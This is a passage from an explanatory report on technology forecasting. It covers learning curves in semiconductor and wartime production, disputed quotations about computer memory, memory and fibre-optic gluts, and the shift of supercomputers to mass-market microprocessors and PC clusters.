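where Z is cumulative production (all the units made so far), C is the cost of a unit at that point, C₁ is the cost of the first one, and b describes how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, whether production goes from 100 to 200 or from a million to two million.

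Slomovic reproduces a curve for DRAM in the 1970s in which the price per bit fell to 68% of its former level with each doubling, so b is about 0.56. After two doublings the price is 0.68 × 0.68, or 46% of where it started, and after five it is about 15%. Ten doublings leave about 2%. They also require about a thousand times as much cumulative production, so the time that they take depends on how fast output grows:

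| | Cumulative output grows 100% a year | Cumulative output grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one doubling | 1 year | 3.8 years |
| Fall in price each year | 32% | 9.6% |
| Price left after ten years | 2% | 36% |
| Time for ten doublings | 10 years | 38 years |

If Wright's law is the whole story, a forecaster of prices has to forecast demand first.

The formula also implies that an order of a given size lowers the price much more early on. If the industry has made only a million chips, a government order for a million more doubles cumulative production and lowers the price by 32%. If the industry has already made a hundred million, the same order adds 1% and lowers the price by about half a percent. On this reasoning, $4 million of orders in 1962 could have lowered the price of chips more than hundreds of millions of dollars of orders in the 1980s.

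Much of the learning in a chip factory concerns yield, the share of chips that work. Slomovic gives typical yields of about 9% for a new product and 26% for a mature one. If the cost of processing a wafer stays the same, this improvement cuts the cost of each working chip by about two-thirds. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes such gains to deliberate work on yields and costs, which does not happen automatically as output rises. An order may therefore help mainly by paying for engineers and giving them production runs to study.

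### Cheaper chips also raise demand

Large orders might make chips cheaper, but buyers also order more chips when prices fall. Economists call this second effect reverse causality, and it can produce a perfect learning curve even if manufacturers learn nothing from production.

If better equipment and new ideas from outside the chip industry lowered the price of chips by 32% every year, regardless of how many were made, buyers might respond by doubling their purchases each year. Cumulative production would then double every year too, and an analyst who plotted price against it would find that the price fell to 68% of its previous level with each doubling, exactly as on the DRAM curve of the 1970s. In this scenario, an enormous government order wouldn't make later chips any cheaper.

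More data of the same kind won't settle the matter, because production of successful technologies tends to grow at a fairly steady percentage each year. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, Wright's law becomes

C = constant × e⁻ᵇʳᵗ

where t is time in years. The price falls by a constant percentage a year, which is also what Moore's law predicts when forecasters apply it to costs. With steady growth the two laws therefore fit the past equally well.

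Real DRAM prices come very close to this. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses data in which the price fell by about 36% a year over 37 years while cumulative production grew by about 89% a year. In logarithms, these rates are 0.446 and 0.634, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.70 for b. Fitting Wright's law directly to the data gives 0.68, so a forecaster learns almost nothing from the learning curve here beyond the two average growth rates.

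The laws give different predictions only when the growth rate of production changes. If DRAM factories had suddenly halved their output, Wright's law would have predicted a slower fall in price, while Moore's law would still have predicted a fall of 36% a year. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs a period when production rose and fell sharply for reasons unrelated to cost.

### Weapons production in the Second World War

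Between 1940 and 1945, the US government ordered aircraft, ships and ammunition because it needed them to win the war, and cut its orders when the need passed. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses this as a natural experiment. One of its examples is an armoured car that Ford began making in May 1943. Production reached 400 a month by September and had fallen sharply by the following spring, but the hours of work per car kept falling.

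They assembled three sets of data. The most detailed has 152 monthly series of the hours of labour that went into aircraft, ships and vehicles. Another gives the cost of 523 military products early and late in the war, partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The last tracks contract prices in the War Department. They then fitted an equation of this form:

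change in log cost = −a − b × change in log cumulative production

Here b measures the effect of experience, as in Wright's law, and a measures the improvement that would have happened anyway over time. The two are nearly impossible to distinguish in ordinary peacetime data, but the wartime swings in production made it feasible to separate them.

| Data | Fall in cost per doubling, after allowing for time | Share of the total fall due to time |
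|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 products | 4% | 60% |
| War Department contract prices | 7% | 54% |

They concluded, in both the earlier version and the journal version (2022), that experience and time each explained roughly half of the fall in costs. Large orders made weapons cheaper, but by much less than a simple learning curve would suggest.

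If the same split held for DRAM in the 1970s, each doubling of cumulative production would by itself have lowered the price by about 18% instead of 32%, and the rest of the decline would have come with the passage of time. There is no strong reason to expect exactly the same split, since most wartime factories made large numbers of a fixed design, while chipmakers bring out a new design every few years.

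The wartime estimates also have weaknesses. The effect of experience varied a lot between products. In the contract prices, it disappeared when the researchers allowed each branch of the War Department its own time trend, though the margins of error were wide. The researchers also had to estimate how much of each product factories had made before the war. Plausible changes to those estimates could raise the share due to time to about 70%, but no higher. Finally, they could not separate the effect of what workers learned on the job from the effect of research spending that grew along with production.

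Another problem, raised by Ilzetzki (2023) in *Learning by Necessity*, is that officials gave orders to the plants they expected to deliver fastest. A plant that was already improving would get more orders, and its record would look like learning from experience. This criticism is relevant to the labour data of Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, since 124 of their 152 series come from aircraft plants.

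To separate the effect of demand from a plant's own efficiency, Ilzetzki used the choice between broad types of aircraft. Whether the country needed more bombers or more fighters depended on military strategy, not on how any particular plant was performing. If plants elsewhere suddenly made more bombers, a bomber plant was probably facing higher demand for reasons unrelated to its own efficiency. Ilzetzki found that each extra 1% of demand raised a plant's productivity, counting both capital and labour, by about a third of a percent.

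The gains were 60% to 100% larger over the following year in plants that had been closer to full capacity at the start of the war. These plants could not meet new orders just by running idle machines or adding a shift, so their managers switched to production lines, subcontracted more work and tried to reduce absenteeism. A large order may therefore raise productivity most when a factory is already near capacity. Buyers can still face higher prices while they wait for the improvements, as memory buyers did in 2026.

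### Learning rates in chip factories

For years economists assumed that the cost of a chip fell by 28% with each doubling of production. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced this number to its origin. Researchers had taken it from a 1983 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which relied on a magazine article and a 1979 study by the Department of Commerce. The Department had calculated it from figures in a 1976 Morgan Stanley newsletter by comparing average prices with total output from 1964 to 1975, without controlling for anything else.

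Irwin and Klenow estimated an average learning rate of 20% from quarterly shipments by individual companies, covering seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992. At that rate, ten doublings of cumulative output leave 11% of the original price, compared with 2% at the 1970s curve's rate of 32%. Part of the gap probably arises because the price per bit also falls when a new generation packs more bits onto each chip, while Irwin and Klenow looked at learning within each generation.

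They also found that a company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a chip that another company made. The knowledge that did leak to competitors reached foreign companies as easily as domestic ones. A government that orders chips from its own manufacturers to give them a lead will therefore help their foreign rivals too, though less.

Experience making one generation of DRAM helped little with making the next. Irwin and Klenow detected an effect in only two of the seven generations, and it was weak. If this is typical, a huge order for today's memory chips makes those chips cheaper but does little to help the industry make their successors, and long-range forecasts are mostly about the successors.

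In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) reached a more hopeful answer for a different part of the industry. They studied foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, using data from 2004 to 2019. They estimated a learning rate of about 22%, close to Irwin and Klenow's, while accounting separately for cost changes that affected every foundry at once. Unlike Irwin and Klenow, they found that experience with one generation of technology lowered a foundry's costs for others. They also found large effects across borders, and learning seemed much weaker when they left these out.

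The two studies may disagree about generations because memory and processors differ, or because the industry had changed by 2004. The newer estimates also depend more on a model. Goldberg and colleagues knew which country a chip came from but not which factory, so they treated each country as a single producer. They note that their measure of learning across borders may include improvements in the machines that foundries everywhere buy from the same suppliers. A buyer who wants cheaper chips benefits either way, but those machines might have improved without the extra orders.

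The best available estimate is still that a chip factory's unit costs fall by about 20 percent each time its cumulative output doubles. Large early orders can therefore reduce costs a great deal, but this effect is too small to explain the whole fall in the price of computing.

### Learning curves as forecasts

A forecaster might not care why prices fall if the curve predicts them. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested such predictions on 51 technologies, including DRAM, transistors, beer and many industrial chemicals. For every past date that the data allowed, they used the previous six years of data to predict later costs, then compared the predictions with what happened. They did this once with Wright's law and once with a steady yearly fall, as in Moore's law.

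Wright's law did only slightly better, even with the true figures for later production. A real forecaster would have to predict production as well and could easily lose this small advantage. The two methods' cost forecasts also tended to err in the same direction, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

The errors could be very large. In the simplest version of their model, with steady growth in production, the typical error of either method is

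σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of the random yearly variation in the logarithm of cost, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes behind the forecast. The first term under the root comes from future surprises, and the second from not knowing the true trend. For DRAM σ is about 0.38. With five yearly changes to go on, a forecast ten years ahead has a typical error of about 2.1 in logarithms, so the real price could easily be eight times higher or lower than predicted. Using 36 yearly changes reduces this to a factor of about four.

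Moore's law is more convenient for forecasters who expect past trends to continue, because it doesn't require a forecast of production. But they can't use it to predict how prices would change if a government or company doubled its orders. They can use Wright's law for that, but only if they already know how much of the past fall in price came from experience.

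## Personal computers and wrong predictions about memory and markets, 1975 to 2002

DRAM prices fell by about 36% a year for decades, so computer designers in the 1970s and 1980s could expect customers to want more memory every year. Designers had to decide how much memory a new machine could ever use, and the decision was hard to reverse once people had bought the machine and written programs for it.

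The most famous prediction about computer memory is attributed to Bill Gates, a founder of the software company Microsoft: "640K ought to be enough for anybody." Nobody has found a record of Gates saying it. He did admit on tape to a milder version, that 640K had seemed enough for ten years, but it lasted only about six.

### Address bits

A computer finds each byte of memory (eight bits, enough for one letter) by its number, called an address. An address of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a processor with n-bit addresses can reach 2ⁿ bytes directly, and each extra bit doubles that amount.

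| Length of address | Bytes it can reach | Usual name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | 64K | Many small computers of the 1970s |
| 20 bits | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | 1 MB | IBM PC, 1981 |
| 24 bits | 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 | 16 MB | IBM PC/AT, 1984 |
| 32 bits | 2³² = 4,294,967,296 | 4 GB | Compaq Deskpro 386, 1986 |

K stands for 1,024 here, so 640K is 655,360 bytes. Adding four address bits multiplies the reachable memory by 16, and going from 16 bits to 32 multiplies it by 65,536.

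Two engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had warned about short addresses before the IBM PC existed. DEC made minicomputers, which were small and cheap enough for a single laboratory or department. In *Computer Structures*, printed in January 1976, Bell and Strecker (1975) looked back on six years of the PDP-11, a minicomputer with more than 20,000 in use. They wrote that providing too few address bits is the only mistake designers can make that is "difficult to recover from".

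They were describing an error by their own company, DEC. It had designed the PDP-11 partly to fix the short addresses of earlier minicomputers, but had to extend the machine's addressing only two years after announcing that goal. Every earlier DEC design had also run out of address space, and only the PDP-10 had lasted ten years before it needed a change.

Bell and Strecker's explanation was that memory prices were falling by 26% a year or more while many customers spent about the same amount on each new system. At 26% a year, the price halves in 2.3 years, so the same budget buys twice as much memory. The computer then needs one more address bit to reach it all. The two estimated that computers needed another bit every two or three years. This rate assumes that budgets stay fixed, so addresses run out sooner if customers also start to spend more.

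Although the rule is simple, designers kept making the mistake because extra address bits add wiring and circuits to every machine from the first one sold, while the benefit comes years later. Bell and Strecker also mention that pressure to deliver a product made it hard to plan for a long lifetime.

### Why the IBM PC stopped at 640K

The IBM PC went on sale in August 1981 with an Intel 8088 processor, which used 20-bit addresses and could therefore reach 1 MB of memory. IBM reserved the upper 384K of addresses for the screen's memory, the permanent code that starts the machine, and future equipment, which left 640K for programs.

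A limit of 640K of memory was high in 1981. According to *The 640 K Barrier* (2017), a history of the problem, the cheapest IBM PC came with 16K and the most expensive with 256K, while the best Apple II had 48K. Yet by 1984 customers were asking IBM to do something about the limit.

Bell and Strecker's rule gives a rough date for reaching 640K, but the date depends heavily on which buyer one starts from:

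| Memory in 1981 | Growth needed to reach 640K | Extra bits | Date at one bit every two years | Date at one bit every three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K, the smallest IBM PC | 40 times | 5.3 | 1992 | 1997 |
| 64K, the most a 16-bit address can reach | 10 times | 3.3 | 1988 | 1991 |
| 256K, the largest IBM PC | 2.5 times | 1.3 | 1984 | 1985 |

Someone with the smallest machine might not have noticed the 640K limit until the 1990s. Judging by the last row, companies that bought the largest machines and ran big spreadsheets on them noticed it within three years. A designer who thought mainly about typical buyers would have considered 640K generous, but the complaints came from the heaviest users.

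The processor's 20-bit addresses limited the IBM PC to one megabyte of memory. That limit mattered more than the split some people blame, which gave programs 640K and reserved the other 384K. If IBM had given programs 768K, the extra 128K would have been equivalent to about a quarter of an address bit and would have delayed the shortage by six to nine months. Even the whole megabyte would have delayed it by two years at most.

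Intel's next processor, the 80286, had 24-bit addresses, enough for 16 MB of memory, and IBM put it in the PC/AT in 1984. But the chip could reach all of it only in a new mode that didn't work with MS-DOS, the Microsoft operating system for which companies had already bought their software. *The 640 K Barrier* estimates that at least 95% of these machines ran at a fraction of their potential because their owners stayed with MS-DOS.

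Intel and the maker of the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 then worked out a way around the limit. They divided 64K of unused addresses in the reserved area into four 16K windows, and a program could point each window at a different piece of additional memory. Moving the windows was slow, and programmers had to rewrite their software to use them. Gates called the scheme "garbage" but supported it. Windows XP removed the last traces of MS-DOS and its limit from mainstream computing in 2001, twenty years after the first IBM PC.

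The serious mistake was underestimating how long people would keep using the design. Better hardware was available after three years, but by then too much software depended on the old design for people to abandon it.

### What Gates said about 640K

Fred Shapiro, the quotations editor who also looked into the "five computers" line, searched for early versions of the sentence. Shapiro's *Quote* (2010), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, gives the oldest known version, from an *InfoWorld* editorial of 29 April 1985. In it Gates recalls setting the limit at 640K and adds that "we thought nobody would ever need that much memory." The editorial gives no place or date for the remark. In November 1988 another *InfoWorld* writer reported that Gates "once said" 640K was more than anyone needed. The familiar wording, with "anyone" instead of "anybody", appeared in the same magazine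 on 1 January 1990, in a history of the decade that placed it next to the launch of the IBM PC.

In the 1985 version, Gates admits a past mistake, but the 1990 version presents the remark as a confident prediction he made in 1981.

In 1996, Gates denied having said that 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody. StorageNewsletter's *640K Ought to Be Enough fo Anybody* (2001) reprints his answer, in which he admits saying "some stupid things and some wrong things, but not this." He added that the address space needed by ordinary software doubles every couple of years, and that Microsoft had known 640K would be adequate for only four or five years. ABC News' *The Quotable Bill Gates* (2008) quotes another denial, in which Gates said that the machine was at one point going to be limited to 512K and that "we kept pushing it up."

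A recording from 1989 contradicts part of this. In the University of Waterloo Computer Science Club's *1989 Bill Gates Talk on Microsoft*, Gates recalled of the decisions made in 1981 that "I felt like I was providing enough freedom for 10 years," and said that people began to see a real problem after only about six. Lincity's *Did Bill Gates say 640k ought to be enough for everyone* transcribes the passage. Gates gave much the same account in the Smithsonian Institution's *Transcript of a Video History Interview with Mr. William "Bill" Gates*, where he described being surprised when complaints came after "five or six years". He also claimed in that interview to have laid out the memory personally, though *The 640 K Barrier* credits IBM's engineers with the layout.

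Ghory (2007), in *Did Bill Gates say the 640k line*, points out that Gates can't have been surprised in this way and also have known in 1981 that 640K would last four or five years. The 1989 version deserves more trust because it is on tape, it is closer to the events, and Gates had no obvious reason to invent a mistake. It doesn't prove that Gates said the famous sentence, and Ghory leaves the question open.

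Ten years instead of six is a modest forecasting error, far smaller than Hartree's three computers for Britain. Gates's 1996 rule of one doubling every two years would have avoided most of it, since going from 64K to 640K takes 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years. In a comment on a *New York Times* blog, someone signing as "billg" also wrote that a new bit was needed every two years or so, and that Microsoft had wanted IBM to use Motorola's 68000 processor, which would have simplified the addressing but came six months too late. Shapiro asked readers whether the comment was authentic, so it is weak evidence of what Gates thought in 1981.

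One contributor to the Lincity page reads the 1985 remark sympathetically. New and incompatible computers were arriving all the time in 1981, so Gates may have assumed that people would discard the PC and its operating system before anyone needed more than 640K.

### Ken Olsen and the computer in the home

Ken Olsen, the founder and head of DEC, supposedly told a meeting of the World Future Society in Boston in 1977, "There is no reason for any individual to have a computer in his home." Many versions of the story add that *Time* magazine printed the remark that year. Shapiro did not find the remark in *Time* or anywhere else from around 1977.

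*Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote* (O'Toole, 2016), a reply to Shapiro, traced the remark to *The Experts Speak*, a 1984 collection of mistaken pronouncements. The book's footnote cites a 1982 interview with David Ahl, a former DEC employee who had once proposed that the company sell personal computers. An account of that episode, also from 1984, places the remark at a meeting of DEC's operations committee, where Olsen listened to the plan and doubted that people had any use for a computer at home. Ahl remembered wincing. Both versions therefore seem to depend on Ahl alone, and he had a reason to remember Olsen's scepticism.

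Olsen gave a different explanation to the writer Edgar Schein in 2000. He argued that DEC's own machines were personal computers of a kind and that his family had used them at home almost from the start. He said he had objected to the idea, popular in earlier decades, of a central computer that would run the whole household. Someone who took food from the refrigerator at night, he explained, would not want to report it to a machine that was planning the week's meals. The fact-checking website Snopes accepts this explanation and classifies the usual story as a legend.

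The explanation is plausible for a speech to futurists, who did talk about automated houses, but it fits badly with the committee meeting, where the subject was a product DEC might sell. Olsen also seems to have doubted personal computers in other settings. In a *Business Week* passage from about 1983, which O'Toole found only as a search-engine excerpt, Olsen predicted that the personal computer "will fall flat on its face in business". In another excerpt, from 1982, Olsen remarked that home computers were sitting unused in closets.

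The business prediction is more useful for forecasters to study than the famous one because it came with a reason. Olsen thought that office workers wanted to share files and would therefore prefer to share a minicomputer. They did want to share files, but offices bought personal computers and networked them instead. Olsen had assumed that because his minicomputers met this need well, no other product could meet it.

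DEC sold mainly to institutions and was the second-largest American computer company at its peak in the late 1980s, so an executive who dismissed the mass market in 1977 could have looked sensible for the next ten years.

### Memory gluts of the 1980s, 1990s and 2001

While computer designers allowed for too little memory, memory makers repeatedly built too many factories. A DRAM factory takes about two years to build, so its owner must forecast demand at least that far ahead. Companies tend to order factories when prices are high, so several order at once. If, for example, they all expect demand for bits to double in two years and build for that, but it grows by only 60%, the industry can make 25% more memory than anyone wants at the old price. Because the owners have already spent so much on the factories, each does better to cut prices and keep running than to stop.

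In 1985, prices of the main DRAM chips fell by more than two-thirds in about a year. Intel, which had sold the first widely used DRAM, left the business, as did most other American makers. After a shortage later in the decade and several very profitable years, companies again added a lot of manufacturing capacity in the mid-1990s, partly because they expected Microsoft's Windows 95 to make people buy more memory. Worldwide DRAM sales then fell from roughly $40 billion in 1995 to about $14 billion in 1998. They recovered to almost $30 billion in 2000 but dropped to about $11 billion in 2001, when sales of computers and telecommunications equipment slumped.

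Use did not fall during these drops in revenue. DRAM makers shipped more bits in 1998 than in 1995. If shipments grew at their long-run rate of about 89% a year, they rose almost sevenfold in those three years. Since revenue fell by about 65%, the price of a bit would then have fallen by about 95%, compared with 74% at the usual decline of 36% a year.

A forecast of the memory market could therefore be far too high in dollars while a forecast of memory use was too low. The two errors may be connected, since the collapse of 1985 came just as business users were running into the 640K limit, and cheaper chips probably helped them fill their machines sooner. Anyone who relied on Bell and Strecker's rule had to allow for gluts, because if the price of memory falls by two-thirds in a year and customers keep spending the same amount, they use up more than one and a half address bits.

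### Internet traffic and the fibre glut

The most expensive overestimate of the period was of how fast internet traffic was growing. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean growth of about 12.5 times a year. Reed Hundt, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, later wrote that data traffic in 1999 had been doubling every 90 days.

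In *Internet growth*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko put the real rate at about 100% a year, or one doubling. *Bytes and bits* (Odlyzko, 2002) gives estimates of the traffic on American internet backbones, the long-distance lines that carry data between networks. The right-hand column below applies the Commerce Department's rate to the December 1997 estimate.

| December | Estimated traffic, terabytes a month | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
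|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16.3 | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | |
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 2,500 to 4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 31,000 to 50,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 390,000 to 630,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 4.9 million to 7.9 million |
| 2001 | 40,000 to 70,000 | 62 million to 99 million |

The claim would have been six times too high after the first year and about 1,500 times too high by the end of 2001. The ranges are wide because network companies kept most of their figures private, but no plausible correction comes near a factor of 1,500.

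The claim had once been true, as traffic grew about 92-fold between December 1994 and December 1996, or one doubling every 112 days. Coffman and Odlyzko's *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998) traced the Commerce Department's figure to a report by the software company Inktomi. The report's data stopped at the end of 1996, as this unusual burst was ending, so the department had published a two-year-old growth rate as a current one.

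The figure also changed its meaning as people repeated it. In *off-topic*, an email to network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traces it from the Commerce Department through Inktomi to Mike O'Dell of UUNet, one of the largest backbone companies. Later in the same discussion, Odlyzko explained that between 1997 and 2001 O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore were mostly talking about UUNet's capacity. A company can double its capacity quickly because it is taking customers from rivals or building ahead of demand, so its capacity growth doesn't show how fast traffic on the whole internet is growing.

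More than a dozen companies built expensive networks because they believed traffic was growing this fast, according to Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*, a repost of an MSNBC story. They laid far more optical fibre than anyone could use. Global Crossing, one of the largest builders, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom, which owned UUNet, followed in July.

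The false growth rate was probably not the only cause of the bubble. Investors were eager to lend, and a dozen companies that each plan to win a large part of the same market will build too much even if they all forecast the total correctly. But *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, a set of Odlyzko's slides, attributes the bubble largely to unrealistic expectations formed "in willful ignorance of existing data". Universities and other large institutions had records that typically showed traffic doubling once a year.

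In 1998, Coffman and Odlyzko used such records to forecast that data would overtake voice on American long-distance networks around 2002 if traffic kept doubling every year. At the end of 2000, voice traffic was about 53,000 terabytes a month and data traffic of all kinds was between 29,000 and 49,000, so one more doubling would put data ahead during 2001. The forecast was right to within about a year, and it needed only measurements already available when the builders were raising their money.

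### Lists of famous failed predictions

Someone who learned about technology forecasting from lists of failed predictions would not expect a fibre glut. USENIX's *Who said that* is a typical list. Its five entries are Watson's five computers, Olsen's home computer, Gates's 640K, a film producer asking in 1927 who wanted to hear actors talk, and a head of the American patent office declaring in 1899 that "everything that can be invented has been invented." In every entry, a person in authority doubts something that later succeeded.

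The quotations are unreliable. The Watson and patent quotations are probably apocryphal. Olsen's comes from a single witness, and its context is disputed. Nobody has found a source for Gates's. Careful people still repeat them. Odlyzko's essay *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites Olsen's doubts about home computers as an example of underestimation, without mentioning the dispute.

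Even if every quotation is accurate, a list of wrong predictions can mislead because of how the quotations were chosen. Suppose that experts make 1,000 forecasts, 500 too high and 500 too low, and an editor prints the ten funniest. Readers enjoy seeing a powerful man dismiss something they now own. Forecasts that were too high are less amusing, and it's often unclear when they have failed. Someone who predicted in 1967 that people would hibernate can always say that it hasn't happened yet. Because the editor doesn't count the forecasts left out, the list can't show how often experts are wrong or in which direction.

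A single case can be more useful to a forecaster than a page of one-line quotations if someone has checked the words, the date and the context. Gates's 1989 talk shows that a person who understood memory very well could misjudge a ten-year need by four years. Forecasters can study the mistake because the reasoning behind it can be recovered.

### Albright's review of forecasts from 1967

A fairer test is to score every forecast in a set made at one time. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) checked the list after that date in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future*.

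Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast independently on a five-point scale. A rating of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 meant a good one that had come true, 3 meant one that might still come true, 4 meant a plain mistake, and 5 meant the forecast left the expert wondering what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met this standard, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

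Albright found about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts correct, compared with fewer than half in each of the other eight fields. The four best-rated forecasts overall included cheap, high-capacity communication around the world and "pervasive business use of computers". Two of the four worst-rated forecasts were about human hibernation, and the other two were about mining with nuclear explosives and cheap defence against ballistic missiles.

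Albright's explanation is that computing was already on a steady course in 1967. Falling costs made it cheaper to experiment, so more people could learn the technology and contribute to it, which kept the trend going. This resembles the mass-market view of progress, although a list of forecasts can't show who was paying for it.

Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser concludes that they probably did not mean something weaker, because they gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities of 17% to 83%. They must therefore have thought the hundred innovations on their main list were more than 83% likely.

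It is harder to say whether 45% is a good score. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so there is no baseline, and many of the forecasts are so vague that the eight judges disagreed about them. The format is also biased in the opposite direction from the lists of famous failures, because a forecast that something will exist by 2000 can fail only by being too optimistic. The scoring could not penalize Kahn and Wiener for any important invention they overlooked.

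In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) discussed the same book but focused on the speed of progress. He wrote that a person in 1966 who extended past rates of progress in materials, transport, medicine and daily life would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only one large field, electronics. This is consistent with Albright's result, in which computing was the field that forecasters got right, because Albright's judges scored whether an innovation arrived, while Kay was writing about how fast a field moved. Kahn and Wiener could correctly predict that businesses everywhere would use computers without knowing how many they would buy, what they would pay or how much memory each computer would need.

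## Mass-market chips in supercomputers and AI research, 1985 to 2021

Until about 1990, the fastest computers ran on specially designed processors that sold in very small numbers. Over the next fifteen years, government laboratories and universities switched to chips developed for desktop computers, and AI researchers later took up chips developed for video games. These two episodes are the best historical evidence for the mass-market view, because in both, ordinary customers were buying the chips in large numbers before the laboratories wanted them.

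### Eugene Brooks and the "killer micros"

Most supercomputers of the 1980s were vector machines, which can add or multiply a whole list of numbers with a single instruction. Cray Research delivered its first, the Cray 1, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1976 and had sold 65 by 1984. *The marketplace of high-performance computing* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 1999) gives a worldwide total of 187 vector machines in 1986 and 530 in 1992. The makers therefore had to recover the cost of each design from a few hundred customers at most.

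A microprocessor is a whole processor on one chip. In October 1989 Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued in an online discussion, *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS* (McCalpin, 1989), that the best microprocessors had already overtaken supercomputers on programs that handle one number at a time. He thought they would need "another few years" to overtake supercomputers on vector programs too. He predicted that future supercomputers would consist of hundreds or thousands of ordinary microprocessors, and that their makers would design little more than the network connecting the chips.

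The programmer Eric Raymond gave the economic reason: "speed goes where the volume market is". A company that sells millions of chips can spend far more on improving them than one that sells a few dozen computers. This is true even without a learning curve, as long as the design cost is large and many buyers share it.

The objections were good. John McCalpin, who replied to Brooks, had programs that ran more than 100 times faster on the ETA-10G supercomputer than on a good microprocessor. He also pointed out that a vector unit needs 24 bytes from memory every clock cycle. Ordinary programs could not use data that fast, so the makers of ordinary chips had a financial reason not to supply it at that rate.

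Some of McCalpin's figures supported Brooks's side, though. The same programs ran only 20 times faster on the ETA-10G than on a new vector workstation, a powerful desktop machine for one scientist. Scientists had to share supercomputers, so anyone who got less than 1.2 hours a day on the ETA-10G (24 hours divided by 20) would finish sooner on a workstation of their own.

The Top500 list, which began in 1993, ranks the world's most powerful computers twice a year by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations. In June 1993 five of the top ten were traditional vector machines. The last of these appeared in the top ten in June 1996, and by November 1998 all ten machines used microprocessors, as Brooks had predicted less than a decade earlier.

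It is less clear that individuals deserve the credit. Strohmaier and colleagues report that manufacturers made the first of these microprocessors for workstations, which were mostly a professional product. PC chips came later. In 1997 ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories, became the first computer to exceed one teraflops (a trillion arithmetic operations a second) on the Top500's test. *TFLOPS performance*, a technical account of the machine, states that every node used Intel's Pentium Pro, a PC processor. The US Department of Energy therefore paid for ASCI Red without having to fund the development of a new processor.

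*Beowulf*, by Ridge, Becker and colleagues, estimated that the PC market was about a hundred times the size of the workstation market. PC processors had more than doubled in speed every year for four years and were catching up with workstation processors. Many PC buyers were offices rather than individual users.

### Clusters of PCs running Linux

In 1994 managers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center wanted a $50,000 machine that could do a billion operations a second (one gigaflops). Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker tried to build it from ordinary PCs joined by a cheap office network, and called the result Beowulf. According to Jarrett Cohen's *Computing with Beowulf* (1999), the first version had 16 Intel 486 processors and reached 50 megaflops, a twentieth of the goal.

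Two years later, two laboratories reached a gigaflops for $50,000 with 16 Pentium Pro processors and a network ten times as fast. The number of processors had not changed, so nearly all of the twentyfold gain came from parts the PC industry had improved for its own customers. One of the two machines, Loki at Los Alamos, averaged 879 megaflops over a ten-day simulation of galaxy formation. Warren and Becker reported that a machine like it would have cost less than $30,000 by August 1997, eleven months after they bought the parts.

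Beowulf clusters ran Linux, an operating system that volunteers wrote and gave away. The Computer History Museum's *Beowulf-Class PC Clusters* explains that the project chose Linux because the team could change the code without the legal complications of Unix, the usual system for scientific computers. They also didn't have to pay a licence fee for each PC. The project contributed most of the software that Linux used to control network cards.

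Volunteers and a government agency both contributed to the software. *The Roots of Beowulf* (Fischer, 2014), which tells the story from the viewpoint of NASA's managers, lists a federal supercomputing programme among Beowulf's origins, along with the open-software movement and the progress of microprocessors.

A cluster could be much better value than a supercomputer for the right problem. Goddard's HIVE, a cluster with 128 Pentium Pro processors, cost $210,000 and took 1.4 hours to divide a large satellite image into regions. The same job took 1.8 hours on 512 processors of Goddard's Cray T3E supercomputer. James Tilton, who wrote the program, estimated that it was 130 times more cost-effective on the HIVE. But his program needed hardly any communication between processors, so it suited the HIVE's slow network.

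Bader (2021), in *Linux and Supercomputing*, argues that the early Beowulf machines were not genuine supercomputers because they could solve only problems that divide neatly into independent tasks. Bader also built Linux systems and has a stake in where the history begins, but the technical point is sound. Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues (2005), in *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing*, give a more typical figure for the advantage of clusters, a factor of ten for programs that don't need much communication.

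That changed what institutions bought. The Top500 contained seven clusters in November 1999 and 294 five years later. Intel processors were in six of the 500 systems in November 2000 and in 318 by November 2004, after Intel improved their memory performance and their handling of 64-bit numbers. By then more than 60% of the machines ran Linux.

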